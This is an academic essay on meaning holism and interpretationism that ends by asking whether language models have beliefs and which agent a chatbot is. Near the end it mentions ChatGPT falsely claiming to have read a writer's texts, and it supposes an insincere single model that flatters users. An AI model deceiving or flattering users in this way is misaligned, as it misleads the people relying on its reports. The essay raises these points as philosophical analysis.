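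Fodor thought that the distinction molecularists rely on was an illusion. In his view, "bachelors are unmarried" seems to differ in kind from "bachelors often live alone" because the only way to tell whether someone is a bachelor is to find out whether he is an unmarried man, and people mistake this fact about evidence for a fact about meaning. There are many ways to recognize a dog, so "dogs are animals" seems less like a definition. Wright (2002), in *Fodor's Epistemic Intuitions of Analyticity*, replies that there are many ways to recognize a bachelor too, yet "bachelors are unmarried" still seems special. A telemarketer with a list of bachelors to call can tell that Smith is one by finding his name on it. Similarly, someone who knows that 2 December was a Tuesday can work out that 9 December is a Tuesday without knowing where Tuesday comes in the week.

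Fodor could answer that the telemarketer's list is reliable only because somebody checked who was married. This answer is harder to give for Tuesday, because counting in sevens doesn't seem to depend on anyone having checked that Tuesday is the second day of the week. Wright also observes that failing to draw a line between two kinds of truth doesn't show that there is no line. This leaves molecularism open but doesn't settle which inferences fix content.

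Even a clear rule would face another problem, because people can apparently doubt almost any inference without losing the concept. Suppose a naturalist announces that squirrels are machines sent from Mars, not animals. (Putnam used a similar example about cats.) Her claim is false, but it still seems to be about squirrels. If so, someone can have the concept of a squirrel without believing even that squirrels are animals.

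### Having most of the role

David Lewis's proposal about "if" made no single inference compulsory, and he applied the same idea much more widely. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) introduces the idea with a detective explaining a murder in a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X fired through the French windows, and so on. His listeners have never heard these names, but they gather that X is whoever did the things he says X did. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

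Now suppose that the detective got one small detail wrong, saying that Y went up to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37. Strictly, his story is true of nobody, but Y is surely still Peacock. Lewis concludes that the names belong to whoever best fits the story, as long as the fit is close enough and nobody else fits equally well. He thought that everyday psychology defines words like "pain" in the same way, using platitudes about the causes and effects of mental states. In *Reduction of Mind*, he says that a state can deserve a name imperfectly and still deserve it well enough. There is no sharp line for what counts as well enough. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston spoke of "dephlogisticated air", and Lewis supposes that there is no fact about whether they meant oxygen or referred to nothing.

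The same idea can apply to concepts. Suppose that ten inferences from "that is a squirrel" make up the defining role of *squirrel*: that it is an animal, has fur, has four legs, has a bushy tail, is smaller than a dog, can climb, eats nuts, didn't hatch from an egg, isn't a bird and isn't a building. Anyone who makes at least eight of these inferences has the concept. The number of sets that qualify is

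C(10,8) + C(10,9) + C(10,10) = 45 + 10 + 1 = 56,

where C(10,8) is the number of ways to choose eight things from ten. Two people who qualify can each lack at most two of the inferences. Between them they lack at most four, so they share at least six. More generally, if the list has n inferences and the threshold is k, any two people who qualify share at least 2k − n.

This allows a good deal of disagreement. Ani can start with all ten inferences, decide that squirrels hatch from eggs, and still have the same concept, not just a similar one, because everyone who meets the threshold has the one concept that the list defines. People who have the concept don't all have to share any one inference. If five people each lacked a different pair of the ten, with no overlap, no inference would be common to all five. So the naturalist can deny that squirrels are animals and still have the concept. The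 view is awkward at the threshold, where someone with exactly eight of the inferences loses the concept if she gives up one more, although she changes her mind no more than Ani did. Lewis would presumably say that the threshold is vague.

This works only if everyone has the same list. If Ani and Sanjay had different lists, they could each accept eight of the ten inferences on their own list without sharing any. Lewis allows only platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. A shared list is plausible for *pain*, since nearly everyone knows that injuries cause pain and that people try to avoid it. It is less plausible for *quark*, or even for *squirrel*, because zoologists, small children and people who live where there are no squirrels may have few platitudes in common.

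The items on the list also need to stay fixed. Ani and Sanjay can both infer "animal" from "squirrel" only if they share the concept *animal*. On the strongest form of holism they don't, since they disagree about sponges. A related proposal by Eric Lormand has the same problem. He suggested that a concept has many meanings at once, one for each rough test a person uses in applying it, and that two people can agree if they share at least one of these meanings. In his example, Larry and his brother Moe both think of birds as the things their mother calls "a bird", though only Larry thinks of them as feathered flying animals.

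Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, reply that if holism is true, the tests are no more stable than the concepts. Suppose Larry learns something new about feathers. This changes his concept *feather*, so it changes the test "feathered flying animal", and therefore *bird*. Since he believes that birds are animals, *animal* changes, then *human*, then *mother*. So the test "thing that Mother calls 'a bird'" changes too, though Larry has learned nothing about what his mother says. They add that sharing tests wouldn't be enough for sharing a concept. If Larry wrongly thinks that birds croak and that Susie is afraid of them, his *bird* may have more in common with Moe's *frog* than with Moe's *bird*.

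Lewis can stop this chain by defining a theory's new words using only words that people understood before they heard the theory. He writes the theory as T[t₁, …, tₙ], where t₁ to tₙ are the new words, and replaces each new word with a variable. The new words then name the things x₁ to xₙ that together make T[x₁, …, xₙ] true, so he can define all of them at once without circularity. The detective's listeners can learn who X, Y and Z are in this way because they already know what an attic is. Similarly, Ani and Sanjay could share *squirrel* through their inferences if they already shared *animal*, *tail* and *nut*. But these concepts need content too, and even if each gets it from another list, some concepts must eventually get theirs another way.

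Margolis and Laurence draw a similar conclusion about Lormand, who suggested that some basic concepts might not depend on the others, or that one could add what a concept refers to as one more of its meanings. They answer that either addition would provide some stability, but only from the part of the theory that isn't holistic.

### An inner factor and an outer factor

Field and Block accept something close to this division. On their *two-factor* theories, a thought has an inner factor, its inferential role, and an outer factor, what it refers to and what would make it true. Block allows the inner factor to be holistic to any degree, and suggests that Fodor's own theory could serve as the theory of the outer factor.

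Suppose someone says that toads cause warts and later denies it. The inner factor has changed, but she was talking about toads and warts both times, and she now rejects what she once accepted. Block compares this to classifying bathtubs. An architect might group them by size and shape and an accountant by price and useful life, and neither is the single correct classification. The inner factor matters when we want to know what someone will do, but usually only the outer factor matters when we want information from her. If a radio announcer says that Bigbucks won the Kentucky Derby, listeners can learn who won without knowing how the announcer thinks of horses.

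Only the outer factor keeps content stable, so the theory faces the atomist's unsolved problems, such as why *cow* doesn't mean *cow or horse on a dark night*. The outer factor also can't be the only measure of agreement. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta and would be horrified to marry his mother, but they are the same woman, so reference alone doesn't distinguish the two thoughts. Block can use the inner factor to explain the difference. But on the holist's view, it is still true that almost no one else thinks about Jocasta in exactly the way Oedipus does.

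Gilbert Harman preferred a single factor, an inferential role that extends out of the head to the things a person perceives and acts on. Block once argued that one-factor and two-factor theories were equivalent, but he withdrew this claim in 1993. A two-factor theorist can confine holism to the inner factor, but a holist with a single factor will most naturally treat all of it as holistic, which brings back the problem about changing one's mind.

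Fodor and Lepore asked what keeps the two factors together. They wondered whether a word could have exactly the inner role of "water" but refer to the number four. A person who used this word would drink when thirsty, carry an umbrella and say that lakes are full of it, but the thoughts she expressed with it would be about a number. Nobody believes such people exist, but if the two factors are independent, it isn't obvious what rules them out.

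Block was puzzled that this was supposed to be a problem for him in particular. Anyone who believes that thoughts have both inferential roles and truth conditions can ask why they go together as they do, and Fodor and Lepore believed in both. He also said he didn't know whether the strange case was impossible. Burge had argued that what a person refers to can depend on her community's usage, and perhaps someone could argue from this that the case is possible. Block is right that everyone who believes in both faces the question, but it seems more pressing for him. Fodor could treat the role of "water" as a fact about how people use a symbol whose content comes from water alone. Block says that the role and the reference together make up a content, so he has more reason to explain why only certain pairs occur.

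Bilgrami offers an explanation, on Block's behalf, of why the two factors can differ but can't vary independently. A person's word refers to something only if she meets certain conditions, and some of these concern her own mind. She has to intend to use the word as her community does, draw a fair number of correct inferences with it, and have suitable ways of recognizing what it applies to. Burge's patient, who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, meets these conditions even though the two factors differ in his case, since he knows that arthritis is a painful disease that mostly affects older people. Someone who thinks that arthritis is a bunch of bullets doesn't meet them, and we wouldn't take him to be thinking about arthritis. In the same way, someone whose "water" referred to the number four would have to get some arithmetic right.

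One might object that Fodor and Lepore were concerned with symbols in the head, and that nobody has intentions about those. Bilgrami replies that the conditions about inference and recognition apply to these symbols anyway. This seems a good answer to the puzzle, but if reference requires a fair number of correct inferences, then the outer factor is no longer atomist, and there is a further question of which inferences are required and how many. Lewis's idea of a good enough fit would help here, as would any other account of how reference can survive changes in the inferences that support it.

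The theory also gives Block an answer to the charge that holists make every belief true by meaning. He used his Twin Earth with very little water to argue that inner contents aren't true or false by themselves. If so, they don't create analytic truths. Fodor thought "brown cows are cows" would be an exception, since it seems true wherever the speaker lives. Block imagines a duplicate of himself in a community that uses "brown" to mean *fake*. If this man defers to his community about what words mean, he will have to admit that he was wrong, since fake cows aren't cows. So it seems that an inference can help fix an inner content without being guaranteed correct. Some philosophers, including Bilgrami and John McDowell, doubt that something that can't be true or false is really a kind of content. Block replies that an inner content explains what a speaker does and, together with her surroundings,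 determines what would make her thought true.

### Content that depends on the context

Bilgrami wants a single kind of content that both connects people to the world and makes sense of what they do from their own point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he avoids instability by distinguishing a concept's *aggregate* content, which depends on everything a person believes about the thing, from its *local* content, which depends only on the beliefs relevant in a particular context.

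Suppose that Sanjay asks Ani whether she wants sugar in her coffee. She may know about the history of sugar plantations, and he may know the chemical formula for sucrose, but the only relevant beliefs here are that sugar is sweet and that it has a certain look, texture and taste. Ani and Sanjay share these beliefs, so their local contents are the same and they understand each other perfectly, even though their aggregate contents differ. In any one context, Bilgrami's view looks like molecularism. But a molecularist such as Devitt would count the same few beliefs in every context, while Bilgrami lets the relevant beliefs change with the situation. This avoids the problem that no single short list of beliefs seems right for every purpose.

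This account works less well when people disagree. Suppose Ani thinks that sugar ruins good coffee and Sanjay thinks that it brings out the flavour. These beliefs are relevant when they are discussing whether to add sugar. If the beliefs count towards local content, then Ani and Sanjay mean different things by "sugar" and aren't disagreeing after all. Telling someone something new raises the same problem, since at first only the speaker believes it.

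Bilgrami's solution is to stipulate that local content includes only what the two parties agree on. Ani and Sanjay can then disagree about the same thing, but local content becomes less useful for explaining what they do. Ani covers her cup with her hand because she thinks that sugar ruins coffee, and the stipulation removes this belief from the content of her concept. Bilgrami could reply that she still has the belief and that it explains her action, even though it isn't part of what she means by "sugar", but an atomist could say the same about all of her beliefs.

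Agreement can also make people seem infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which someone asks for a product that comes from only one kind of plant, and the answer is "sugar". If both speakers believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, that belief is relevant and shared, so it helps to fix what "sugar" means in their conversation. The answer then seems correct by definition, but it is wrong, because a great deal of sugar comes from beets. Bilgrami probably can't reply that the meaning of their words depends on who is judging them, with a better-informed listener bringing a new context, because he thinks that local contents are psychologically real.

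If Ani talks about sugar over coffee on Monday and at the dentist's on Tuesday, different beliefs may be relevant each time. Contextual content can explain how she and Sanjay understand each other on Monday but not, by itself, what it means for her to believe the same thing about sugar on Tuesday.

### Many sets of beliefs with the same content

In *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, Henry Jackman (1999) argues that holists don't need to leave any beliefs out. He holds that content can depend on all of a person's beliefs and still be stable, much as an election result depends on every vote but can stay the same when a few votes change.

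Let B be the set of all a person's beliefs, and let f be the function that takes B to the content of her concept *squirrel*. The two claims are then:

- *Dependence*: for each belief, there is some possible B in which changing that belief would change f(B).
- *Instability*: for every possible B, any change in B changes f(B).

Instability requires f to be one-to-one, so that different sets of beliefs always have different values. Dependence also allows f to be many-to-one, so that f(B₁) = f(B₂) for some different B₁ and B₂.

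Jackman compares this to a final grade. Suppose a class has five tests, each out of 20, and a total between 80 and 89 earns a B. Ani scores 17, 16, 18, 17 and 16. Sanjay scores 20, 20, 20, 20 and 4. Both total 84, so both get a B, even though their scores differ on every test. Every test counts towards the grade, since a zero on any of them would have lost Ani her B. But if she had scored one point lower on one test, her grade would have been the same. Lewis's proposal requires two people with the same concept to share a minimum number of inferences, whereas on Jackman's view their beliefs can be very different, as long as the function gives the same result.

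Jackman suggests that a word refers to whatever would make the greatest number of a person's beliefs true, with more weight given to the beliefs that matter most to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a coffee mug. If Ani decides that her favourite mug is in the study and not, as she had believed, in the kitchen, her word "mug" will still refer to mugs, since they still make most of her beliefs about mugs true. The weights matter when people make mistakes. Someone who regularly calls salamanders "lizards" would have more true beliefs of the form "that's a lizard" if his word referred to salamanders as well. But he also believes that all lizards are reptiles and that he uses the word as zoologists do, and these beliefs are more important to him. So his word refers only to lizards, and he is wrong about the salamanders.

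This is probably the best way for a holist to explain how people change their minds, because it gives Ani a content that is strictly the same before and after. But just as a single point can change a grade near a boundary, one small change in Ani's beliefs might alter what she was thinking about if they were so confused that they fitted two kinds of animal almost equally well. That may be the right result for someone so confused. The function also gives only a word's reference, so it assigns the same content to Pierre's "London" and "Londres", and Jackman allows that a second, finer-grained kind of content may be needed as well.

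Not every holist can use this reply, either. If a content simply *is* an inferential role, different roles cannot have the same content. Block takes this view of narrow content. David Chalmers, who has a more recent theory of two kinds of content, does not, because he thinks that something like inferential roles might ground contents without being identical to them.

### What a community infers, and what one ought to infer

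Another way to loosen the tie between content and a person's own beliefs is Brandom's social account, on which the inferences that fix a word's meaning are those a community endorses. Ani and Sanjay can then mean the same thing by "sponge", and Ani is simply wrong about sponges. But a defender of this account has to say who belongs to the community and whether the majority or the experts speak for it. Experts also change their minds about something nearly every day. If every inference they endorse counts, the meanings of everyone's words will change nearly as often, and the problem about disagreement will return between generations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is also unclear how the community itself could be mistaken.

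Brandom avoids some of this by counting the inferences that people *ought* to make, whether or not anyone makes them. Chemists have changed their views about gold, but what one ought to infer about its atomic number has always been the same. This allows for error, even by a whole community, but some instability remains. Whether people ought to infer that an ounce of gold is worth less than an ounce of platinum changes with prices, yet nobody thinks that the meaning of "gold" changes with them. Defenders of the view therefore tend to count only inferences that would remain good if circumstances were different, which brings them closer to molecularism.

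Brandom also has to explain why someone who uses the word "gold" ought to infer that the stuff has atomic number 79. He can't answer that "gold" refers to gold, which has that atomic number, because he wants to explain reference in terms of norms. He therefore needs to find the source of the norms in how people treat one another's claims. Block can't do the same, because he wanted inferential roles to explain what goes on inside a single person.

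## Interpretationism: content read off the whole system

Whereas Brandom looks for the source of content in how people treat one another's claims, interpretationists look at everything that a single system does. On their view, a person has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of her assigns. The interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make most sense of all the person's behaviour together, rather than picking out a state in the head and asking what it is about. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed the best-known versions.

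### Charity and the intentional stance

Davidson imagined a *radical interpreter*, who has to work out what a speaker means and believes while knowing neither in advance. Suppose she hears a stranger call out "moku" whenever a squirrel runs past. The word might mean *squirrel*, and he recognizes the animal. Or it might mean *rat*, and he mistakes squirrels for rats. What he says depends on both what he means and what he believes, so she can't infer either from this observation alone.

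Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly consistent and, by her own standards, mostly right. With his beliefs fixed in this way, she can work out what his words mean, and she translates "moku" as *squirrel*. She can then identify mistakes. If he says "moku" at an animal she can see is a marten, and the light is poor where he is standing, he is probably wrong. But she can't interpret him as wrong about nearly everything. Davidson thought that a mistaken belief can be about squirrels only if the person has many true beliefs in the background, so a creature whose supposed beliefs came out mostly false would have no beliefs.

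In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's constraints, which he also called charity, is that Karl should believe and want what is reasonable given the life he has led. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Others connect Karl's attitudes to his language, for example by requiring his sentences to mean what he uses them to express. Lewis's charity makes more allowance for bad evidence. If Ani learned about sponges from a misleading old picture book, Lewis's interpreter will expect her to think they are plants.

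Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the thing will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, one works out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act rationally. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really is a believer.

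Dennett imagined Martians who could predict all human movements from physics alone. They would foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered shares. But they would miss that many other movements of his fingers or vocal cords would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs are patterns like the one the Martians miss. A pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing them item by item, even if the description contains some errors.

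### Beliefs without a place in the head

Dennett once reported a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know when playing against the program, but no part of it represented this rule. The tendency came from many parts working together, none of which was about when to move the queen.

Block's inferential roles belong to particular inner states, such as an internal sentence with links to other sentences. Interpretationists don't need such states. Lewis called "beliefs" a bogus plural and compared having beliefs to having the mumps. He thought content belongs primarily to a person's whole state of belief, which might represent the world more like a map than a list of sentences. So Ani could believe that squirrels climb trees even if there were no fact about which inner state carries that belief.

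Mrs. T could still say that McKinley had been assassinated but no longer knew whether he was dead. Crediting her with the belief that he had been assassinated predicts her answer to one question and very little else. An interpretationist like Dennett can say that once we know this, there is nothing more to discover about whether she *really* believed it, even if a mental sentence about McKinley had survived intact.

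Interpretationism is holistic because the whole pattern of behaviour fixes each content. But a change of belief need not alter every content. When a squirrel bites Ani, the best interpretation of Ani may change only in whether Ani believes that squirrels are harmless.

### What Ani will pay for nuts

An interpreter's main difficulty is that beliefs and desires can compensate for each other. Suppose Ani buys nuts to put on her windowsill in the hope that a squirrel will come, and will pay up to £3 for a day's supply. If a visit has probability p in her opinion and is worth v to her, she should pay up to p × v. At least two interpretations fit:

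- She thinks a visit is 75% likely and values it at £4.
- She thinks a visit is 25% likely and values it at £12.

Changing the price of nuts won't distinguish these two interpretations, since on both she stops buying above £3. But a bet might, such as a ticket that pays £1 if a squirrel comes that day. She should pay up to 75p for the ticket on the first interpretation and only 25p on the second. Suppose she pays 75p.

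The first interpretation now looks right, but the second can still be saved by adding an assumption about what Ani values. Suppose money is worth three times as much as usual to her on days when a squirrel comes, and a third as much on days when none does. Then the ticket is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to her, and paying a price c costs her 0.25 × 3c + 0.75 × c/3 = c. So she should pay up to 75p even though she thinks a visit is only 25% likely. The same adjustment works for any bet on whether a squirrel will come, because rescaling what things are worth to her in each case can offset the change in probabilities, leaving their products, and therefore her choices, the same.

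Hardly anyone would accept this second interpretation, because nothing in Ani's life explains why a pound should be worth nine times as much on some days as on others. But that is a judgement about what it is reasonable to want, and it comes from charity, not from her bets. Asking her would help, and she might well say that squirrels come on most days, but strictly the interpreter also has to work out what she means by "most".

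### Indeterminacy

If two interpretations fit everything a person would do and satisfy all the other constraints equally well, most interpretationists say there is no fact about which is correct. Davidson thought this *indeterminacy* was no more worrying than the choice between giving a temperature as 50°F and giving it as 10°C.

The comparison with temperature scales works best when a rule converts one interpretation into the other, as with Ani's bets. Even then, "she thinks it likely" and "she thinks it unlikely" sound more like a disagreement than two temperature scales do. Davidson could reply that this is because we usually hold the rest of the interpretation fixed. If we hold fixed what money is worth to her, only one of the two fits her bets.

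Dennett accepted a more radical kind of indeterminacy. Two interpreters could find different patterns in the same person's behaviour and sometimes make different predictions, each getting some wrong, and no deeper fact would make one of them right about what the person believed. He expected such cases to be rare, because it is hard to construct even a large crossword with two complete solutions, and an interpreter has far more clues about a person than a crossword provides. Lewis thought that if two very different interpretations ever satisfied all the constraints perfectly, we must have overlooked a constraint.

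### Finding out what someone thinks

Fodor and Lepore object that how we find out what people believe doesn't settle what believing it consists in. Even if a radical interpreter has to assume that people are mostly right, this shows only that she will fail with people who are mostly wrong, not that such people can't exist. Ludwig makes a similar point about holism. An interpreter has to judge her theory as a whole, because any part of it might conflict with the evidence. But astronomers also judge their theories as wholes, and nobody concludes from this that what makes something a comet depends on everything else in astronomy.

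Lewis answers that he was asking how the physical facts about Karl make it the case that Karl believes what he does, and the constraints are part of the answer. He was not describing a way to find out what Karl believes, since nobody could know every physical fact about him. Davidson's answer relies on the public nature of language. People learn what words mean by observing what others say and do, so he thought there could be nothing more to what a speaker means or believes than a fully informed observer could discover.

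Davidson's argument seems stronger for words than for thoughts, since a child doesn't have to learn the contents of her own thoughts by watching other people. Lewis's answer meets the objection, but it gives an atomist little reason to give up atomism, because Fodor also had an account of which facts fix content, namely the causal connections between squirrels and a symbol in the head. The choice between the two accounts depends on whether a system could behave just as a believer does and still believe nothing.

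### Block's machine

Block described such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his example, programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. For that hour, it can discuss any subject as well as a person can. But Block thought that all the intelligence was the programmers' and that the machine had none of its own.

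If he is right, behaving like a believer isn't enough to be one, because how a system produces its behaviour also matters. One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the person typing had only a thousand sensible choices at each of thirty turns, the machine would have to store 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So we needn't worry about meeting one, but a claim about what belief *is* should cover impossible machines too, unless there is a reason to exclude them.

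An interpretationist can either accept the machine as a thinker or add a condition. Pelczar takes roughly the first option in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that the right pattern of inputs and outputs is enough for a mind, whatever internal structure supports it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes *pure* interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, from *supplemented* interpretationism, on which some background conditions must also hold. One such condition could ban stored answers, and another could exclude thermometers, which might qualify as believers on some pure versions. But adding conditions gives up part of the original idea, because facts about the system's internals then help determine whether it has beliefs at all, even if they need not determine which beliefs it has.

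Language models don't seem to be lookup tables. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point to further results from Othello-GPT, the small network trained on lists of moves. Othello has four possible opening moves. Researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move from the training data, and the network still played those games as well as the others. A machine that only looked up stored games could not have done this.

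### The Hog Argument

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They begin with what they regard as plain observation. Ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and tells you that it's Paris. They then add a network of links between kinds of mental state:

1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
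2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Answering a question is an action.
5. Anything that acts has intentions.
6. Anything that has intentions has goals.
7. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

So a system that answers questions also has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals. The links between these states are holistic only in a weak sense. The kinds of state occur together, but this doesn't imply that the content of a belief about Paris depends on the content of any other belief.

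Cappelen and Dever are not strictly interpretationists either, because they offer "an argument from evidence, not an argument from metaphysics". They claim only that answering questions is strong evidence of knowledge, not that knowledge consists in it. This protects them from Fodor and Lepore's objection, and they point out that even an atomist like Fodor could accept the links as true of any creature we are likely to meet. It also gives them a reply to Block. If we find Jones holding a knife over a corpse, the bare possibility that he is innocent doesn't make us doubt his guilt. In the same way, the bare possibility of a mindless machine that talks well doesn't cancel the evidence that ChatGPT understands us. A critic has to find a feature that such a machine lacks, show that minds need it, and show that language models lack it too.

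They also consider an atomist called Adam, who agrees that the chatbot Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They reply that teachers set tests because correct answers show what students know. If Claude's answer didn't come from knowledge, Adam couldn't explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right, and he would have no reason to consult it again.

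The first premise is the most doubtful. Cappelen and Dever defend it by saying that people are extremely good at detecting minds, with an accuracy they would put well over 99%. But people built this record in a world where almost nothing without a mind could hold a conversation. Developers train language models on human writing, so a model could produce the signs people rely on even if it lacked what usually lies behind them. One of Cappelen and Dever's own examples is that ChatGPT will read over your work if you ask it to edit something. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a conversation in which ChatGPT assured a writer named Guinzburg that it could do this and appeared to read her texts, although it was not retrieving them. Cappelen and Dever can reply that further conversation exposed the error, as they think it usually does with errors about minds.

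They are also sceptical about looking for a model's thoughts among its parts. Suppose researchers find the image that most strongly activates some neuron in a network, and it looks to them like a dog's snout. The researchers' description can't make it an image *of* a snout for the network, so something else has to. Similarly, if a cluster of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, you would not be thinking about Argentina.

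### What ChatGPT wants, and which thing wants it

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models. In a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates. In his view, plates exist simply because the best theory in geology includes them. In the same way, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the best theory of its behaviour includes them. Goldstein and Lederman call this *objective interpretationism*. It doesn't require structured representations inside the system, and it treats beliefs as real rather than a convenient fiction.

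The blog's author replied that geologists infer plates as things that cause earthquakes, and wondered whether we can infer beliefs as causes too without positing anything inside the system. The question is fair because a plate is a slab of rock that one could drill into, while on Goldstein's view there may be no single thing in a model that is the belief. Dennett's Martian example suggests an answer, since the stockbroker's wish to buy shares explains why he placed the order without being any particular movement of his fingers. Philosophers still dispute whether explaining the order in this way makes the wish a cause.

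Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give one reason for thinking that the best theory of a model's behaviour will include attitudes such as intentions. A photocopy gets its meaning from the original, and much of a model's new text might likewise get its meaning from human writing. This is harder to believe when a model invents a name for something new and uses it. One explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to that thing. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them.

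Even if the attitudes are real, "ChatGPT" could refer to several things. The same weights serve a great many conversations at once, writing poetry in one and playing chess in another, and small changes in wording can change what they produce. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies:

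- Each session produces a separate agent. The one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry.
- There is one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

These replies are rival interpretations of the same outputs, one with many sincere agents and the other with a single insincere one. Further behaviour could help decide between them. If a model stopped flattering people once it had reason to think flattery would displease them, that would be some evidence for a single insincere agent, though a defender of separate agents could say that the new context had produced an agent with different desires. Tests of whether models choose consistently, and of whether their activations separate truths from falsehoods, are also relevant to deciding between the two interpretations.

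Goldstein and Lederman prefer to assign beliefs and desires to agents that correspond roughly to conversations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion about "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that leave open whether a model has real beliefs and desires. He identifies the thing we talk to with a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, not with an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Tying agents to conversations fits the evidence well, because a conversation is usually where behaviour is coherent enough to interpret. But it makes "the model still believes p" hard to understand. On this view, retraining or just starting a new chat produces a new agent, and we can say at most that it believes p as its predecessor did.

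Jonathan Birch doubts that even one conversation contains a lasting agent. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might process successive replies, connected only by the transcript. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at each appointment. Full notes don't make the next doctor the same person. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, answer that two running copies of a model, unlike two doctors, are exact functional duplicates. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* draws a comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from click to click even though many machines around the world maintain it. An interpretationist can add that where the computing happens makes no difference to the behaviour she has to explain.

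Keeling and Street's own candidate is the *character*, the person-like figure that appears in the conversation. They don't locate its mind in the model. In their view, the user and the model create the character together, as two players in a game of Dungeons & Dragons create a queen and her bard. They consider the character a real pattern in Dennett's sense because people can't practically predict the conversation without it. This explains how a character could survive a switch from one model to another halfway through. Their account applies less easily to a model that works alone for hours on a piece of software, because no user is there to help create a character, though the model's behaviour may be just as easy to predict from what it seems to want.

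## Can similarity of meaning replace sameness of meaning?

Many holists accept that nobody strictly shares a belief or changes her mind, but say that people come close enough for ordinary purposes. After the bite, Ani's concept of a squirrel is not strictly the one she had the day before, but it is very similar to it, and to Sanjay's. In much the same way, a chatbot's character that continues after a switch from one model to another will probably be slightly different afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Harman, Block, Churchland and Brandom among those who have given versions of this reply.

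Replacing sameness of meaning with similarity is a natural suggestion, since we can generalize about tall people even though hardly any two people are exactly the same height. But height is a single number, and it is less clear what it would be for two contents to be close.

### Nixon, leopards and imitation diamonds

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue that even if someone could define similarity of meaning, it couldn't do the jobs that philosophers want meaning to do.

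One job of a theory of meaning is to specify when sentences are true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. An ordinary theory gets this result by assigning Nixon to the name and the property of being dead to the predicate. Suppose a theory instead assigned to "is dead" a range of properties similar to being dead. Being in a coma near death is quite similar to being dead, so the sentence could be true on this theory while Nixon was still alive. It doesn't help to call the sentence *roughly* true when Nixon's state is similar to death, because dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

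Sameness of meaning also helps explain how words combine. "Brown" has to contribute the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat". If it only contributed something similar each time, its meaning could change from phrase to phrase until the first and last meanings had little in common. A cat is like a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard is like an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat isn't much like an explosion.

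Translation raises a related problem. A translation manual is finite but has to cover infinitely many sentences, so it pairs up words and gives rules for building sentences from them. Fodor and Lepore doubt that sentences built from words with similar meanings would themselves be similar in meaning. Suppose Ani and Sanjay use "squirrel" for the same animals, except that Ani also includes chipmunks. The word means something very similar for both of them, but "the smallest squirrel in the park" may refer to a different animal for each.

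Lastly, we explain what people do by their beliefs and desires. Someone who wants a diamond, and believes she can get one only by going to a certain shop, will probably go there. This explains her trip only if what she wants is the same as what she thinks the shop has. Imitation diamonds are very similar to diamonds, but she wouldn't go if she thought the shop sold imitations instead. Fodor and Lepore add that a landscape with a hungry tiger in it can look very like one without, and that telling such things apart is a large part of what minds are for. Similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which.

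These objections seem decisive against a theory that gives up sameness of content altogether, but most holists can keep sameness within one person's thoughts at a given moment. They need similarity only between different people, or between one person's thoughts at different times. They can say that Ani's word "brown" makes exactly the same contribution to every phrase she uses at that moment, and that what she wants is exactly what she believes the shop has. Block relied on this sameness within a person when he let psychological laws range over contents that perhaps only one person ever has. This answers the objection about composition, and it answers the one about desires if the person acts on the desire soon after forming it.

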